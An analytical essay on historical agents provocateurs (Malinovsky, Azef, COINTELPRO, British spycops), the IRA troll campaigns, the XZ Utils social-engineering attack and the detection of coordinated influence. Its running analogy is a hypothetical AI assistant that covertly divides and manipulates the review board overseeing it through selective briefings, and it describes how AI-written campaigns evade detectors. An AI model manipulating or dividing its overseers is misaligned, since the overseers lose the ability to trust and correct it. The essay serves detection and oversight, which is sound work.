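Roman Malinovsky, a metalworker and trade union leader, became an informer for the Okhrana, the tsar's secret police, in 1910. Two years later he joined the central committee of Lenin's Bolsheviks and won a seat in the Duma, the Russian parliament.

The Bolsheviks and the Mensheviks, the two main wings of Russian Social Democracy, had been feuding since 1903. Their deputies in the Duma elected in 1912, six Bolsheviks and seven Mensheviks, still sat as a joint group, and many of their working-class supporters wanted the two wings to reunite. But Stepan Beletsky, the director of the police department, later told investigators that he had instructed Malinovsky to deepen the split as much as possible.

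Malinovsky did this in public, through speeches and negotiations with his fellow deputies. In autumn 1913 the six Bolsheviks demanded equal standing with the seven Mensheviks, left the joint group when they did not get it, and formed their own with Malinovsky as chairman. The Mensheviks protested, and the argument spread through the socialist press.

Lenin also wanted this break and had been pressing the deputies to make it. A loyal Bolshevik in Malinovsky's seat would probably have given much the same speeches and cast the same votes, so Malinovsky's conduct did little to show whether he was a police agent or a sincere partisan. The decisive evidence was his dealings with the police, which became fully known only after the revolution of 1917. The review board would face the same problem if the assistant privately urged the security officer to hold out against the engineer, because the officer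 might have done so anyway, and for good reasons.

It is also unclear whether the police benefited. Lenin wrote in *"Left-Wing" Communism* (1920) that Malinovsky had betrayed scores of good comrades to prison and death, but had to help educate tens of thousands of new Bolsheviks through the legal press to keep his cover. Lenin had an obvious interest in playing down the mistake. Still, the police had helped the faction that took power four years after the split become more independent, so dividing an opponent can leave the more dangerous part intact.

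### Inciting a group to crime

Some provocateurs help a group commit violence rather than trying to divide it. Peter Urbach worked undercover for West Berlin's domestic intelligence service among the city's radical students. In April 1968, after a gunman shot the student leader Rudi Dutschke, Urbach supplied petrol bombs to protesters outside the Springer publishing house, who set delivery vans on fire. He later supplied explosives and weapons to militants.

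Incitement of this kind can damage a group that has no internal quarrel. The members may agree enthusiastically on the act, then be harmed when they lose public support or the police gain grounds to arrest them. An investigator of incitement would look for the person who first proposed the crime or provided the means, whereas an investigator of a campaign of division would look for who told each side what about the other. If an assistant persuaded all five members of the review board to exceed their authority, and the company dissolved the board as a result, that would resemble Urbach's work. It would be covert steering of conflict only if the assistant had also tried to influence a dispute among people.

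The FBI sometimes tried to divide people and incite violence at the same time. Its letter to Jeff Fort was meant to separate two groups by provoking one to attack the other. In New Haven, an informant joined a heated conversation among the members of a group, took one side to raise the tension, and left once the members started hitting each other.

### How much of the damage did the agents cause?

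The FBI was unusually frank about its intent in its records, but they are a poor measure of success. Field offices had to report results about every ninety days, and headquarters told them to claim credit when they were unsure whether an action had caused a result. Agents who reported a good result often received a commendation or a bonus. Even so, the Church Committee found that field offices reported results for only 527 actions, or 22% of those approved.

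Some of the other 78% may also have had an effect, since an office could not always see what a letter had done to a friendship, and some people would have hidden their doubts even from an informant. But the reported successes are also uncertain. In one case, the husband of a woman active in two protest groups suspected that she was unfaithful and had been making inquiries. The FBI wrote to him anonymously to confirm his suspicion, without knowing whether it was true. The couple separated. The field office conceded that the letter was probably not the only cause, but insisted that it had "contributed very strongly".

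The Church Committee found that senior FBI officials wanted violent confrontations between the Panthers and their rivals and approved tactics designed to bring them about, but it could not establish a direct link between any specific FBI effort and a particular act of violence. The cartoons can't explain the killings at the university, which came first. They more plausibly helped end the truce in April, because the FBI recorded an informant's report that they were "really shaking up" the Panthers. But the truce might have failed without them, since both groups were armed and one had recently killed two of the other's members.

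The chain of evidence is strongest for the first letter to Cleaver, because the FBI recorded what it sent, whom Cleaver blamed and whom he then expelled. Cleaver's final break with Newton had other causes as well. The two men were an ocean apart, the party was short of money, and Newton was purging members. FBI headquarters attributed Newton's harshness only "in part" to its operations.

David Cunningham, in *There's Something Happening Here* (2004), studied the memos that FBI headquarters and field offices exchanged about the New Left and the Klan. He found that the pattern of FBI actions depended a good deal on the bureau's internal organisation, not just on how active or threatening the local targets were. The Panther files include an example of pressure from headquarters, which in February 1971 gave 29 offices eight days to submit proposals for disrupting the party. A thick file may therefore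 reflect orders to produce proposals more than the harm done to the group.

Christian Davenport's *How Social Movements Die* (2015) follows the Republic of New Africa, a black nationalist organisation founded in Detroit in 1968 that sought an independent state in the American South. Davenport used the group's records and police files on it to study both the repression and the group's internal life. He attributes its decline to raids, arrests and surveillance combined with factional conflict and lost trust, and finds that the group coped worse with forms of repression it had not prepared for. On this account, it makes little sense to assign each cause a fixed share of the blame, because suspicion of informers does more harm in a group whose members already distrust one another.

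The agents in these cases probably did more to worsen and prolong disputes than to create them. This makes their work harder to detect, because members can point to real grievances that predate it. If an agent makes a genuine quarrel last until August when it would have ended in April, the agent is still responsible for the harm done in those extra months.

### What the operations had in common

In each case the operator knew things about one side that the other side did not. The FBI had wiretaps, the Stasi had files, and Malinovsky sat in the Bolsheviks' private meetings. The board's assistant would have this advantage from the start, because all five members confide in it. The risk grows when people seldom speak directly, as with Newton and Cleaver, because neither can easily ask the other whether a report is true.

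The operators also hid whose interests they served, but in different ways. The FBI often hid who had written a message. Malinovsky spoke under his own name but hid his employer, and the Stasi could use a genuine official summons while hiding the reason for it. Checking who sent a message would therefore expose the FBI's method but not the other two.

Most operators watched the results and adjusted. When a forged letter provoked Cleaver into telephoning Newton, the FBI listened to the call and learned of new disaffection in the party. Its San Diego office responded to a truce with more cartoons. An investigator can rarely see this adjustment in a single message, and has to compare the timing of the messages with changes in the dispute.

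Finally, group members usually took the decisive steps themselves. A chronology of the Panthers' split based on public events would list the expulsions, Cleaver's television interview and Newton's response, all of which were Panthers' own decisions, and would not mention the FBI.

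## What exposed the provocateurs, and what failed to?

Members of infiltrated groups often suspected there was a spy, and sometimes they suspected the right person. But they also suspected loyal members, and a practised agent could explain most things away. In the best-documented cases, proof came from police files, officials who talked or identity papers, not from studying the group's quarrels.

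### Azef and Malinovsky

Yevno Azef began selling information to the Okhrana in 1893, as a student in Germany. Ten years later he took charge of the terrorist branch of the Socialist Revolutionary Party, one of the main parties opposing the tsar. He organised the assassinations of the interior minister in 1904 and the tsar's uncle in 1905, while betraying many of his comrades to the police.

By early 1906 an Okhrana officer who resented Azef had anonymously warned the party that Azef and a man named Tatarov were informers. Party members killed Tatarov that April but could not believe the accusation against Azef, whose assassinations had given him enormous prestige.

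Late that year another officer, Mikhail Bakay, told the magazine editor Vladimir Burtsev that the party's leadership included a spy codenamed Raskin. Bakay did not know Raskin's real name. Burtsev came to suspect Azef after seeing him ride through St Petersburg in an open cab when most revolutionaries were in hiding, but he couldn't persuade anyone important in the party.

In 1908 Burtsev contrived to meet Alexei Lopukhin, a former director of the police department, on a train leaving Cologne. Lopukhin confirmed that Azef was a police agent. Three veteran revolutionaries heard the case for a month in Paris and decided the party should take it seriously. Azef secretly visited Lopukhin and pressed him to retract. Lopukhin instead repeated the story to a senior party member in St Petersburg, and then to three party representatives in London. Azef fled in January 1909, more than fifteen years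 after he first wrote to the Okhrana.

Malinovsky's career as an informer took seven years to come to light. The Menshevik leader Julius Martov called him a spy in January 1913, but Martov led the rival faction and Lenin dismissed the charge. Two Bolsheviks also believed that Malinovsky had betrayed them to the Moscow police. In May 1914 a deputy interior minister, fearing a scandal, made him resign from the Duma and leave the country with 6,000 roubles.

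Malinovsky's sudden departure revived the rumours, and a Bolshevik commission investigated them. He told the commission that the police had forced him out by threatening to publicise an old charge of attempted rape. The charge was real, and admitting to it probably made the rest of his story more believable. The commission cleared him.

After the revolution of February 1917, crowds raided the secret police's offices and investigators began to identify informers from the files. The first searches found no evidence that would convict Malinovsky, but later that year police records and the testimony of former officials proved he had been an informer. He returned to Russia in 1918. At his trial he did not deny the charges, and the Bolsheviks shot him the same day.

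Each party heard the correct accusation three or four years before accepting it. The parties' doubts were understandable, since one accuser was anonymous, another was a factional enemy, and both agents had done things for their parties that seemed impossible for a police spy.

### The burglary at Media and the Stasi's files

Some Black Panthers guessed that the FBI had forged a letter to them, but they could not prove it. Evidence began to emerge on 8 March 1971, when antiwar activists broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and took more than a thousand documents, which they began mailing to newspapers and politicians. The sociologist Gary Marx (1979) reports in *External Efforts to Damage or Facilitate Social Movements* that more than two hundred of the political cases in these files involved left-wing or liberal groups, and only two involved right-wing ones.

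One of the stolen papers contained the word COINTELPRO, which meant nothing to outsiders. The FBI ended the programmes the month after the theft. Carl Stern, a television reporter, asked what the word meant, sued when the government would not tell him, and obtained the first documents in December 1973. The Senate's investigation revealed much more from the files in 1975 and 1976, about twenty years after the first programme began.

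In East Germany, citizens occupied local Stasi offices in December 1989 and the Berlin headquarters in January 1990, partly to stop officers from destroying records. Since 1992 people have been able to read the Stasi's files on them. The dissident Vera Wollenberger learned from the files that her husband had informed on her. A file could also clear someone whom friends had shunned as an informer, if it contained the Stasi's plan to spread that rumour.

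### False identities in Britain

From 1968 to 2008 the Special Demonstration Squad, a secret unit of London's Metropolitan Police, sent officers to live for years as members of political groups. By early 1974 officers routinely took the names of dead children, according to the Undercover Policing Inquiry's *Tranche 1 Interim Report* (2023). Anyone who checked such a name would find a genuine birth certificate, but could also find the death certificate if they kept looking.

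Richard Clark joined the squad in 1974 and posed as "Rick Gibson", an activist in the Troops Out Movement, which wanted British soldiers to leave Northern Ireland. He soon became its London organiser. In September 1976 two members of Big Flame, a small socialist group, confronted him with the real Rick Gibson's birth and death certificates. Clark claimed to be on the run from the police and got away unharmed, but his managers withdrew him at once.

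It is unclear why Big Flame investigated Clark. Richard Chessum, an activist who had worked closely with Clark, later heard that its members checked Clark's background because he had applied to join. A fellow officer remembered Clark saying that he had slept with two women and given them different accounts of his past. The inquiry found no first-hand evidence of what prompted the investigation, and both explanations could be true.

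The squad's annual report for 1976 praised Big Flame for its "practical ingenuity in the field of investigation". Even so, the squad lasted another three decades, and its methods became a public scandal only after 2010.

Mark Kennedy's exposure helped cause that scandal. He worked for a newer police unit, the National Public Order Intelligence Unit, and had lived among environmental activists as "Mark Stone" since 2003. In July 2010 his girlfriend found a passport in his real name. He explained it away at first, but she and her friends searched further. When they confronted him in October, he admitted he had been a police officer. The Court of Appeal later described him as "arguably, an agent provocateur" for his part in a plan to occupy a power station.

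Journalists, a former undercover officer and women whom officers had deceived into relationships exposed more cases, and the government announced the public inquiry in 2015. Its 2023 report, which covers the years up to 1982, concludes that the end did not justify the squad's methods. Only three of the groups the squad penetrated in that period posed a threat that could have justified long-term infiltration.

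So far, the inquiry has not described a campaign of division like the FBI's. A former manager told it that the squad encouraged officers to become treasurers or membership secretaries to gain information, but discouraged posts that involved "direction setting and incitement". Some officers took such posts anyway. These cases therefore show more about how groups discover a false identity than how they discover someone stirring up conflict.

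Public hearings on the squad ended in September 2026, according to The Justice Gap's *The uncertain future of the Spycops inquiry*. Hodge Jones & Allen, the law firm representing many of those affected, expects the next interim report in 2027, according to its *Undercover Policing Inquiry*. Kennedy's unit belongs to a later stage of the inquiry that may never happen, according to Pump Court Chambers' *Years of missed opportunities and intrusion of privacy*. In July 2026 the Home Office asked for views on the inquiry's remaining structure and scope in *Future of the Undercover Policing Inquiry* (2026). Many of the people the police had spied on boycotted the questionnaire. They believe ministers want a pretext to shut the inquiry down, as Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance's *Spycops Survivors' Damning Report on State's Bid to Stop Inquiry* (2026) reports.

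### Which signs gave proof?

| Sign | Where it appeared | What it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and defectors | Azef, Malinovsky, COINTELPRO, the Stasi | Usually proof |
| False biography | "Rick Gibson", Kennedy | Proof of a false identity, but not of the employer |
| Money or access without explanation | Azef's open cab, Kennedy's ready cash | Suspicion, unless someone traced the source |
| Stories that differ between listeners | Possibly "Rick Gibson" | A reason to check further |
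| Disputes that follow one person | Malinovsky | Weak suspicion |

How much a defector's testimony can be trusted depends on the defector's access and motives. Lopukhin had run the police department and repeated his account to several people separately, and the government exiled him to Siberia for it. The officer who sent the anonymous warning was also right, but the party could not check what he knew or why he was writing.

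Checking someone's biography works against an outsider with an invented past. Around 1970, American antiwar activists were recommending it to one another as simpler and less exhausting than suspecting everyone. Such checks would have done little against Azef or Malinovsky, who used their own names and had real histories in the movement. A false name also did not prove that "Rick Gibson" worked for the police, since radical groups sometimes attracted people hiding from the police.

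Money can have an innocent source too. Activists nicknamed Kennedy "Flash" because he always seemed to have cash, but they kept trusting him for years. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow from 1985, paid cash for a large house and said his wife's family was rich. The evidence against him became much stronger when investigators noticed that his bank deposits tended to follow his meetings with a Soviet diplomat.

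*How to counter the growing threat of agent provocateurs* (Waging Nonviolence, 2021) tells a story in which the American labour leader A. J. Muste investigated a man who was urging strikers to turn violent. Muste discovered that someone was paying the man to do it and told the strikers, who stayed peaceful. Without evidence of the payment, Muste would have had only the man's violent opinions, which a sincere striker could also have held.

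Marx drew attention to this problem in a 1974 study of informants and agents provocateurs, whom he considered neglected participants in social movements. In *The Invisibilities of Social Control*, Deflem (1992) summarises Marx's argument that police action can itself cause lawbreaking, and that a provocateur may intend it to. An infiltrated group's record of militancy therefore doesn't show how militant its members would have been if left alone. It also doesn't show who the agent was, because sincere militants make the same proposals as provocateurs.

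People who have been told different stories by the same person can find out by talking to each other, without an archive or a defector. This may be what exposed "Rick Gibson" after only two years, if Clark's fellow officer remembered correctly. But people lie to lovers and colleagues for many reasons, so a discrepancy is mainly useful for deciding whom to check. The Panthers compared two forged letters and still suspected their own members.

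A history of disputes was the least useful sign, because it fitted Lenin as well as it fitted Malinovsky. It would also easily have missed Clark. Trotskyists and independents repeatedly clashed at the London committee meetings he attended for his branch, and activists accepted him partly because he seemed non-sectarian.

Another of the squad's officers, known as "Jim Pickford", resigned from his anarchist group in December 1976 in protest against its "minority tendency". A fellow officer, whose evidence the inquiry accepted, said that Pickford had fallen in love with an activist and wanted to tell her the truth, and that his managers had withdrawn him. The other members probably saw his exit as one more factional resignation.

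### When vigilance hurt the loyal

The American Communist Party expelled William Albertson as an informer in 1964, after he had been a member for almost thirty years. The FBI had planted forged papers on him, including a letter that offered an agent information for a "raise in expenses". Albertson could not find work, his friends shunned him, and his house burned after arson threats. In a memo quoted by Gary Marx, the FBI called him the "most active and efficient functionary" of the party's New York district and said his expulsion had crippled the party's work there. The FBI later tried to recruit him as a real informer, and he refused.

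Bad-jacketing, or framing someone as an informer, worked on Albertson because the party was looking out for informers. The party had documentary evidence, which is ordinarily the best kind, but the document was forged, and the FBI's own record of the forgery eventually cleared him. If a group expels people because of a document, its opponents have a reason to forge one.

The FBI also tried to spread general suspicion. One directive recommended more interviews with New Left activists because these would "enhance the paranoia endemic in these circles" and make people think that "there is an FBI agent behind every mailbox". This required no forgery, since friends might suspect an activist who had spoken to the FBI, even to refuse it. Cunningham and Noakes (2008), in *What if she's from the FBI?*, argue that such covert control harms both organisations and their individual members indirectly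 as well as directly.

Suspicion of informing was sometimes fatal. Members of the Black Panther Party tortured and killed Alex Rackley in 1969 after accusing him of informing. Members of the American Indian Movement killed Anna Mae Aquash in 1975, amid rumours that she was an informer. People still dispute how far the FBI was responsible for the suspicions in either case.

Strict internal security did not always stop infiltrators either. The Workers Revolutionary Party, a British Trotskyist group, imposed tight security even at well-attended meetings and took elaborate precautions at its education centre, but two Special Demonstration Squad officers still infiltrated it. One of them concluded that the precautions served mainly to make the party's leaders seem important.

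Professional spy-catchers have made the same mistakes. In December 1961 the KGB officer Anatoliy Golitsyn defected to the United States and told the CIA that it had a Soviet mole. He also warned that Moscow would send false defectors to discredit him. James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence, believed him. The warning made Golitsyn's theory very hard to refute, because Angleton could treat contrary evidence as Soviet deception. When another KGB officer, Yuri Nosenko, defected in 1964 and contradicted parts of the theory, the CIA locked him up for more than three years.

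The CIA investigated around forty of its officers, some of them because they matched vague clues such as a surname beginning with K. It found no mole among them. Peter Karlow, one of the first suspects, had to resign in 1963, and others saw their careers stall. In 1980 Congress passed a law allowing the agency to compensate them. The hunt also left many officers with a distaste for mole-hunting, which is one common explanation for why the agency took nine years to catch Ames.

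Albertson's and Golitsyn's cases suggest two dangers for the review board. If its members start looking for whoever is dividing them, the assistant could supply evidence against the security officer. If they decide in advance that any sign of the assistant's innocence is part of the deception, no evidence could clear it.

### What the exposed cases cannot show

Every agent in these examples is known because something exposed him. This creates a selection problem, so the examples can't show how often detection works. Ten exposed agents might be ten out of twelve or ten out of a thousand.

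"Rick Gibson" lasted about two years before exposure, Malinovsky and Kennedy seven, and Azef more than fifteen. Averaging these figures would probably underestimate how long such agents last, because it leaves out those nobody has found yet.

The evidence about these signs has a similar bias. Historians remember Azef's cab ride because he turned out to be guilty. No one recorded how often loyal revolutionaries took open cabs, so we can't tell how unusual his behaviour was. The exposed agents may also have been the careless ones, which would make false papers and unexplained cash look like more reliable signs than they are.

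*Notes On The Discovery, Collection, And Assessment Of Hidden And Dirty Data* (Marx, 1984) describes four ways in which discrediting secrets come out: accident, willing disclosure, deception and coercion. The discovery of Kennedy's passport was an accident, Lopukhin talked willingly, and Stern's lawsuit was coercion. Marx adds that traces involving a victim are more likely to become public if the victim knows about the harm, can be identified, learns of it soon and does not fear retaliation. A person who has fallen out with a friend over a forged letter usually does not know they have been wronged. Operations that divide people may therefore be underrepresented even among known covert operations.

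London's police acknowledged in an internal report, probably written in 2014 or 2015, that some people might have had relationships with undercover officers without ever realising it. The police chose not to tell them, according to The Justice Gap.

A complete list of agents would solve much of the selection problem. The Stasi's files come close to one for some parts of East German life, although its foreign intelligence branch destroyed most of its records. The British inquiry is examining 139 undercover officers who spied on more than 1,000 groups, according to Newsio's *Police spies sex and lies report finds undercover tactics unjustified* (2023). A researcher could count how many of the 139 the groups identified before a journalist, a colleague or the inquiry named them. That would give a detection rate for one country's undercover police, but mostly for spying, since few of these officers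 are known to have tried to divide a group.

Even that count would have gaps. Morning Star's *Police admit destroying files in Spycops inquiry* reports that the police destroyed files on antiwar campaigners, unions and several individuals before the inquiry began. Officers can also mislead investigators. One officer, who infiltrated two groups between 1998 and 2005, told a police investigation in 2013 and the inquiry in 2022 that he had not had any sexual relationships. In July 2026 he admitted to one, after a member of the public happened to see another witness give evidence and came forward. The researcher would also need to know how many loyal members the groups had wrongly accused, and police files would record only some of those accusations.

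## How were online campaigns that played both sides detected?

From about 2014, a St Petersburg company called the Internet Research Agency (IRA) ran fake American accounts on several sides of the same political disputes. It belonged to Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman close to Vladimir Putin. Americans arguing under its posts could not see that accounts on both sides had the same sponsor. Evidence of the link came mainly from social media companies, which had records of the accounts and of who had paid for their advertisements.

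According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, the ten most active Facebook pages run by Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA) included "Stop A.I.", which opposed illegal immigration, and "Brown Power", which supported immigrants' rights. In mid-November 2016 the IRA organised two rallies in New York, one for the newly elected Donald Trump and one against him.

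### Two rallies outside one Islamic centre

The IRA's "Heart of Texas" page, which eventually had over 250,000 followers, advertised a protest to "Stop Islamization of Texas" at noon on 21 May 2016 outside the Islamic Da'wah Center in Houston. Its "United Muslims of America" page, with more than 325,000 followers, advertised a rally to "Save Islamic Knowledge" at the same place and time. Neither set of advertisements mentioned the other event.

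The IRA ran the operation from St Petersburg and spent $200 on it. Nearly 15,000 people saw the advertisements, according to PolitiFact, but few came. KUT's *Confederate Rally in Houston Cited in Mueller Report* (2019) describes small crowds on both sides, including a handful of protesters with a "White Lives Matter" banner. Local news agencies covered the events live as the two groups confronted and insulted each other.

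The protesters on both sides in Houston were Americans who held the opinions they were shouting, so nobody at the scene could have exposed the IRA by checking whether the other side was real. The two sides were linked by the buyer of the advertisements. In September 2017 Facebook announced that it had found about 3,000 advertisements connected to some 470 fake accounts and pages, and it later attributed them to the IRA. The Senate committee found that the IRA had paid for almost all its advertisements in roubles. The committee described the Houston case at a public hearing in November 2017, almost eighteen months after the rallies.

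The committee acknowledged that it had depended largely on the companies to identify Russian activity. A review board would similarly depend on the assistant's supplier if only the supplier could see what the assistant had told each member.

### How the IRA used its accounts

Linvill and Warren (2018), in *Troll Factories*, read the tweets of 1,133 IRA accounts and sorted the accounts into five types.

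| Type | Accounts | Tweets | What they posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right troll | 617 | 663,740 | Nativist and populist messages, support for Trump |
| Left troll | 230 | 405,549 | Messages on racial, sexual and religious identity |
| News feed | 54 | 567,846 | Links to real news, mostly local |
| Hashtag gamer | 110 | 216,895 | Word games, some with political jokes |
| Fearmonger | 122 | 10,161 | A false story about poisoned turkeys |

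The IRA used both left and right trolls to help Trump. The left trolls attacked his opponent, Hillary Clinton, and praised Bernie Sanders, her rival for the Democratic nomination. The right trolls also attacked moderate Republicans. People who inflame both sides of a dispute may therefore still want one side to win, so an investigator shouldn't expect them to treat the two sides evenly.

Accounts rarely changed type, and the operators tended to work on one type at a time. But on 6 October 2016, left and right trolls both began posting heavily and continued for at least 14 hours. The next day, WikiLeaks began publishing the emails of Clinton's campaign chairman. A joint surge like this could help an investigator connect accounts that never agree. Alone, it would be weak evidence, because big news also makes real opponents active at the same time.

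From that October, the left and right trolls mostly stopped writing their own material. *Engaging with others* reports that more than 90% of their output was reposts from accounts outside the IRA. By May 2017 they had promoted over 100,000 such accounts, most of them small. An investigator who read these posts would mostly have found the words of sincere people. The assistant's selective briefings to the security officer and the lawyer likewise contained nothing false.

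### Did the campaign divide Americans?

Facebook estimated that up to 126 million Americans had encountered the IRA's material, but that figure measures reach rather than effect. Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, looked for an effect by combining Twitter's records with two surveys of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats from late 2017. They compared 44 people who first interacted with an IRA account between the surveys with 1,106 who never had. They found no significant effect on any of six measures, two of hostility towards the other party, two of political ideology, and two of which political accounts people followed.

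A simple comparison with a group of just 44 has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least 0.43 standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed a modest one. Bail and colleagues also ran a longer comparison, from 2016 to 2018, with 213 people who had interacted with the IRA. It again found no effect, but it measured only ideology, not hostility.

In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied the 2016 election by linking repeated surveys of 1,496 Americans to the posts that could have appeared in their Twitter feeds. Just 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts, and strong Republicans saw about nine times as many of these posts as Democrats or independents. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes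 in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

Together these studies are fairly good evidence that the IRA's tweets did not polarise the average American Twitter user. But neither study randomly assigned exposure, and neither covers Facebook, where the IRA organised the Houston rallies. A street confrontation needs only a small crowd, which would hardly affect a national average. Eady and colleagues write in a summary of their work that the campaign may still have had other consequences.

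The results also don't transfer easily to a small group that relies on one assistant. In the last month of the 2016 campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. By contrast, an assistant that summarises the board's meetings and drafts its members' messages could supply most of what they learn about each other between meetings.

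### How coordination detection works

Coordination detection looks for accounts that behave more alike than independent people normally would. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general version of the method, which has four steps:

1. Represent each account by what it shares and when, such as its links, images, hashtags or reposts.
2. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is.
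3. Keep only the unusually strong links between accounts.
4. Group the linked accounts into clusters and inspect each one.

*A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) searched for accounts that were attacking the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation, by linking accounts that had reposted the same tweet within ten seconds of its publication. Studies of this kind often then cluster the accounts with an algorithm that looks for groups with many links inside them and few to the outside.

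Suppose an analyst counts how often two accounts share the same link within an hour of each other. Accounts A and B each post 20 times in a week, while account C, a busy news service, posts 500 times. The raw counts need adjusting, because an account that posts as often as C will match many others by chance. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) divides the number of matches by the square root of the product of the two accounts' post counts, which is 20 for A and B and 100 for A and C.

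| Pair | Matches | Divisor | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 | √(20 × 20) = 20 | 0.40 |
| A and C | 10 | √(20 × 500) = 100 | 0.10 |
| B and C | 10 | √(20 × 500) = 100 | 0.10 |

If the analyst keeps only links above 0.25, the link between A and B is the only one that remains. Without the adjustment, the news service would have looked the most suspicious of the three. Antonakaki and Ioannidis had this problem in their first tests, when ranking by raw counts placed large genuine channels above the fake ones.

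The analyst still doesn't know why A and B are so similar. One person may run both, or two friends may read the same newsletter and post its links in the morning.

The method detects fake agreement, so it also tends to miss campaigns that play both sides. If the operator of A and B ran another account that argued the opposite case, that account would probably share few links with them and end up in a different cluster. A detector that compared slogans and links would likely have missed the connection between Heart of Texas and United Muslims of America. An analyst could have connected them by comparing the time and place of their events, or the accounts that paid for their advertisements.

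### Who gets flagged by mistake

Genuine activists often coordinate. If a union asks its members to share a petition at noon, their accounts will form a tight cluster, even though none of them are fake. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that people can also act alike without planning to, for example when they react to the same news. The inspection step has to separate such groups from a covert operation, because similarity scores alone can't.

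Some mistakes also remain after inspection. In November 2017 a US House committee published a list of IRA accounts that included at least four belonging to ordinary people, whom journalists later tracked down with help from Linvill and Warren. The committee removed those accounts from its next list, in June 2018, but Linvill and Warren found another 18 on that list that seemed to behave like normal people, and six that were selling things such as diets and essay-writing services. By wrongly listing a person's account, Congress publicly called them a Russian agent, which is close to bad-jacketing even though nobody intended it.

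### XZ Utils

Detecting coordination requires many posts to compare. But in the XZ Utils case, a handful of emails from apparently separate people helped an attacker gain control of software that much of the internet relies on.

XZ Utils is a free file-compression package included in most versions of Linux. For years its maintainer was Lasse Collin, a volunteer who decided which changes to accept. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him small, useful improvements. The following spring two apparent users, Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, complained on the mailing list that the project was moving too slowly. "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer," Kumar wrote. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do and reminded them that the project was an unpaid hobby. Ens expressed sympathy, then suggested that he hand over part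 of the work.

By the end of June 2022 Collin was calling Jia Tan practically a co-maintainer, and by March 2023 Jia Tan was publishing new versions. A version released in February 2024 contained a backdoor that would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on many Linux servers.

Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the XZ Utils backdoor while testing something else. He noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual, and he traced the delay to XZ Utils. He published his findings on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the backdoor's release. By then the backdoor had reached some test versions of Linux but not the widely used stable ones.

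People looked closely at the old emails only after that. Kumar and Ens had almost no other public presence, which led many to conclude that they were sock puppets. Nobody has publicly proved who was behind any of the three names. In 2022 the emails would have been weak evidence, because new users of a mailing list often have no history there and the complaint about slow releases was fair.

Collin had the authority to approve or reject changes, so his position was much like an overseer's. The pressure succeeded by presenting a real weakness of the project as a reason to share that authority. The attack was discovered through its technical effects, and people understood the social pressure only afterward. Similarly, examining the files the assistant changed might reveal more than the review board members' argument about them.

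### What language models change

The IRA's operation cost about $1.25 million a month, and much of that presumably paid for staff. A language model can write in hundreds of voices for far less and adapt each message to its reader.

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried this on people who had not consented. From November 2024 to March 2025, their AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments on the Reddit forum r/changemyview, where members invite others to challenge their opinions. Some accounts posed as invented people, including a rape survivor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another model first guessed the recipient's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts.

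In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI's comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did, and that no user had voiced a suspicion that the accounts were AI. Reddit later said it had detected many of the accounts, but the forum's volunteer moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them. The researchers decided not to publish after moderators and members protested. Their comparison with human comments was not randomised, and people on this forum have asked to hear opposing views. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people can fail to notice they are talking to AI accounts than that such accounts would be as persuasive elsewhere. It also tested persuasion and did not try to set members against each other.

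AI companies can also catch such accounts because they can see what users ask their models to write. In June 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned users, probably in China, who were generating posts on both sides of divisive American issues. Members of another operation had used ChatGPT to draft a performance review describing their work, and OpenAI could match the description to activity on social media. Anthropic reported in April 2025 that a commercial influence service had used Claude to run more than 100 fake political personas and to decide when each should comment on, like or share other people's posts. None of the material went viral.

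An AI company's record of prompts can connect two opposed accounts even when their public posts have nothing in common, but the company sees only what happens on its own service. Someone who runs an open-weight model on private hardware leaves no such record, so these reports probably overrepresent careless operators.

In 2026 researchers also warned about AI swarms, groups of AI accounts that pursue a shared goal and adjust to each other and to their audience. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* that each account can behave normally while the group steers a discussion. They simulated debates among 200 artificial people and added 80 AI agents who argued against the majority. Opposition to capitalism rose from 2% to 35%, but opposition to feminism rose only from 0% to 0.5%. In a smaller simulation with 50 artificial people, one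 AI agent whose posts everyone could see raised opposition to abortion from about 10% to 43%. A single source that reaches everyone may therefore matter as much as a swarm, and the board's situation is closer to the single source. The artificial people were all language models, so the size of these shifts may not carry over to humans.

Detectors have had mixed results. *Adaptive Causal Coordination Detection for Social Media* (2026) reports an F1 score of 87.3%, which combines the share of coordinated accounts a detector catches with the share of accounts it flags that are in fact coordinated. But its test data include tweets that human employees of the Internet Research Agency wrote years ago. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) notes that newer campaigns have adapted by varying their accounts' posting intervals and imitating the language of genuine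 communities.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis ran a more direct test. They took real posts from up to 195 channels on the messaging service Telegram, most of them about wars in the Middle East and Ukraine or wider geopolitics, and added AI-written campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 fake channels. Each fake channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus either one or four that pushed an invented story. Because they had planted the campaigns, they knew which channels were fake.

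Each detector's score is the chance that it ranks a random fake channel above a random genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A detector that looked for identical text scored perfectly against copied posts but only 0.36 to 0.53 once the AI reworded each one. A timing detector fell from at least 0.95 to about 0.5 when the channels spread their posts over six hours. A third detector looked for shared links and was useless when the campaign left them out. An operator can easily make all of these changes.

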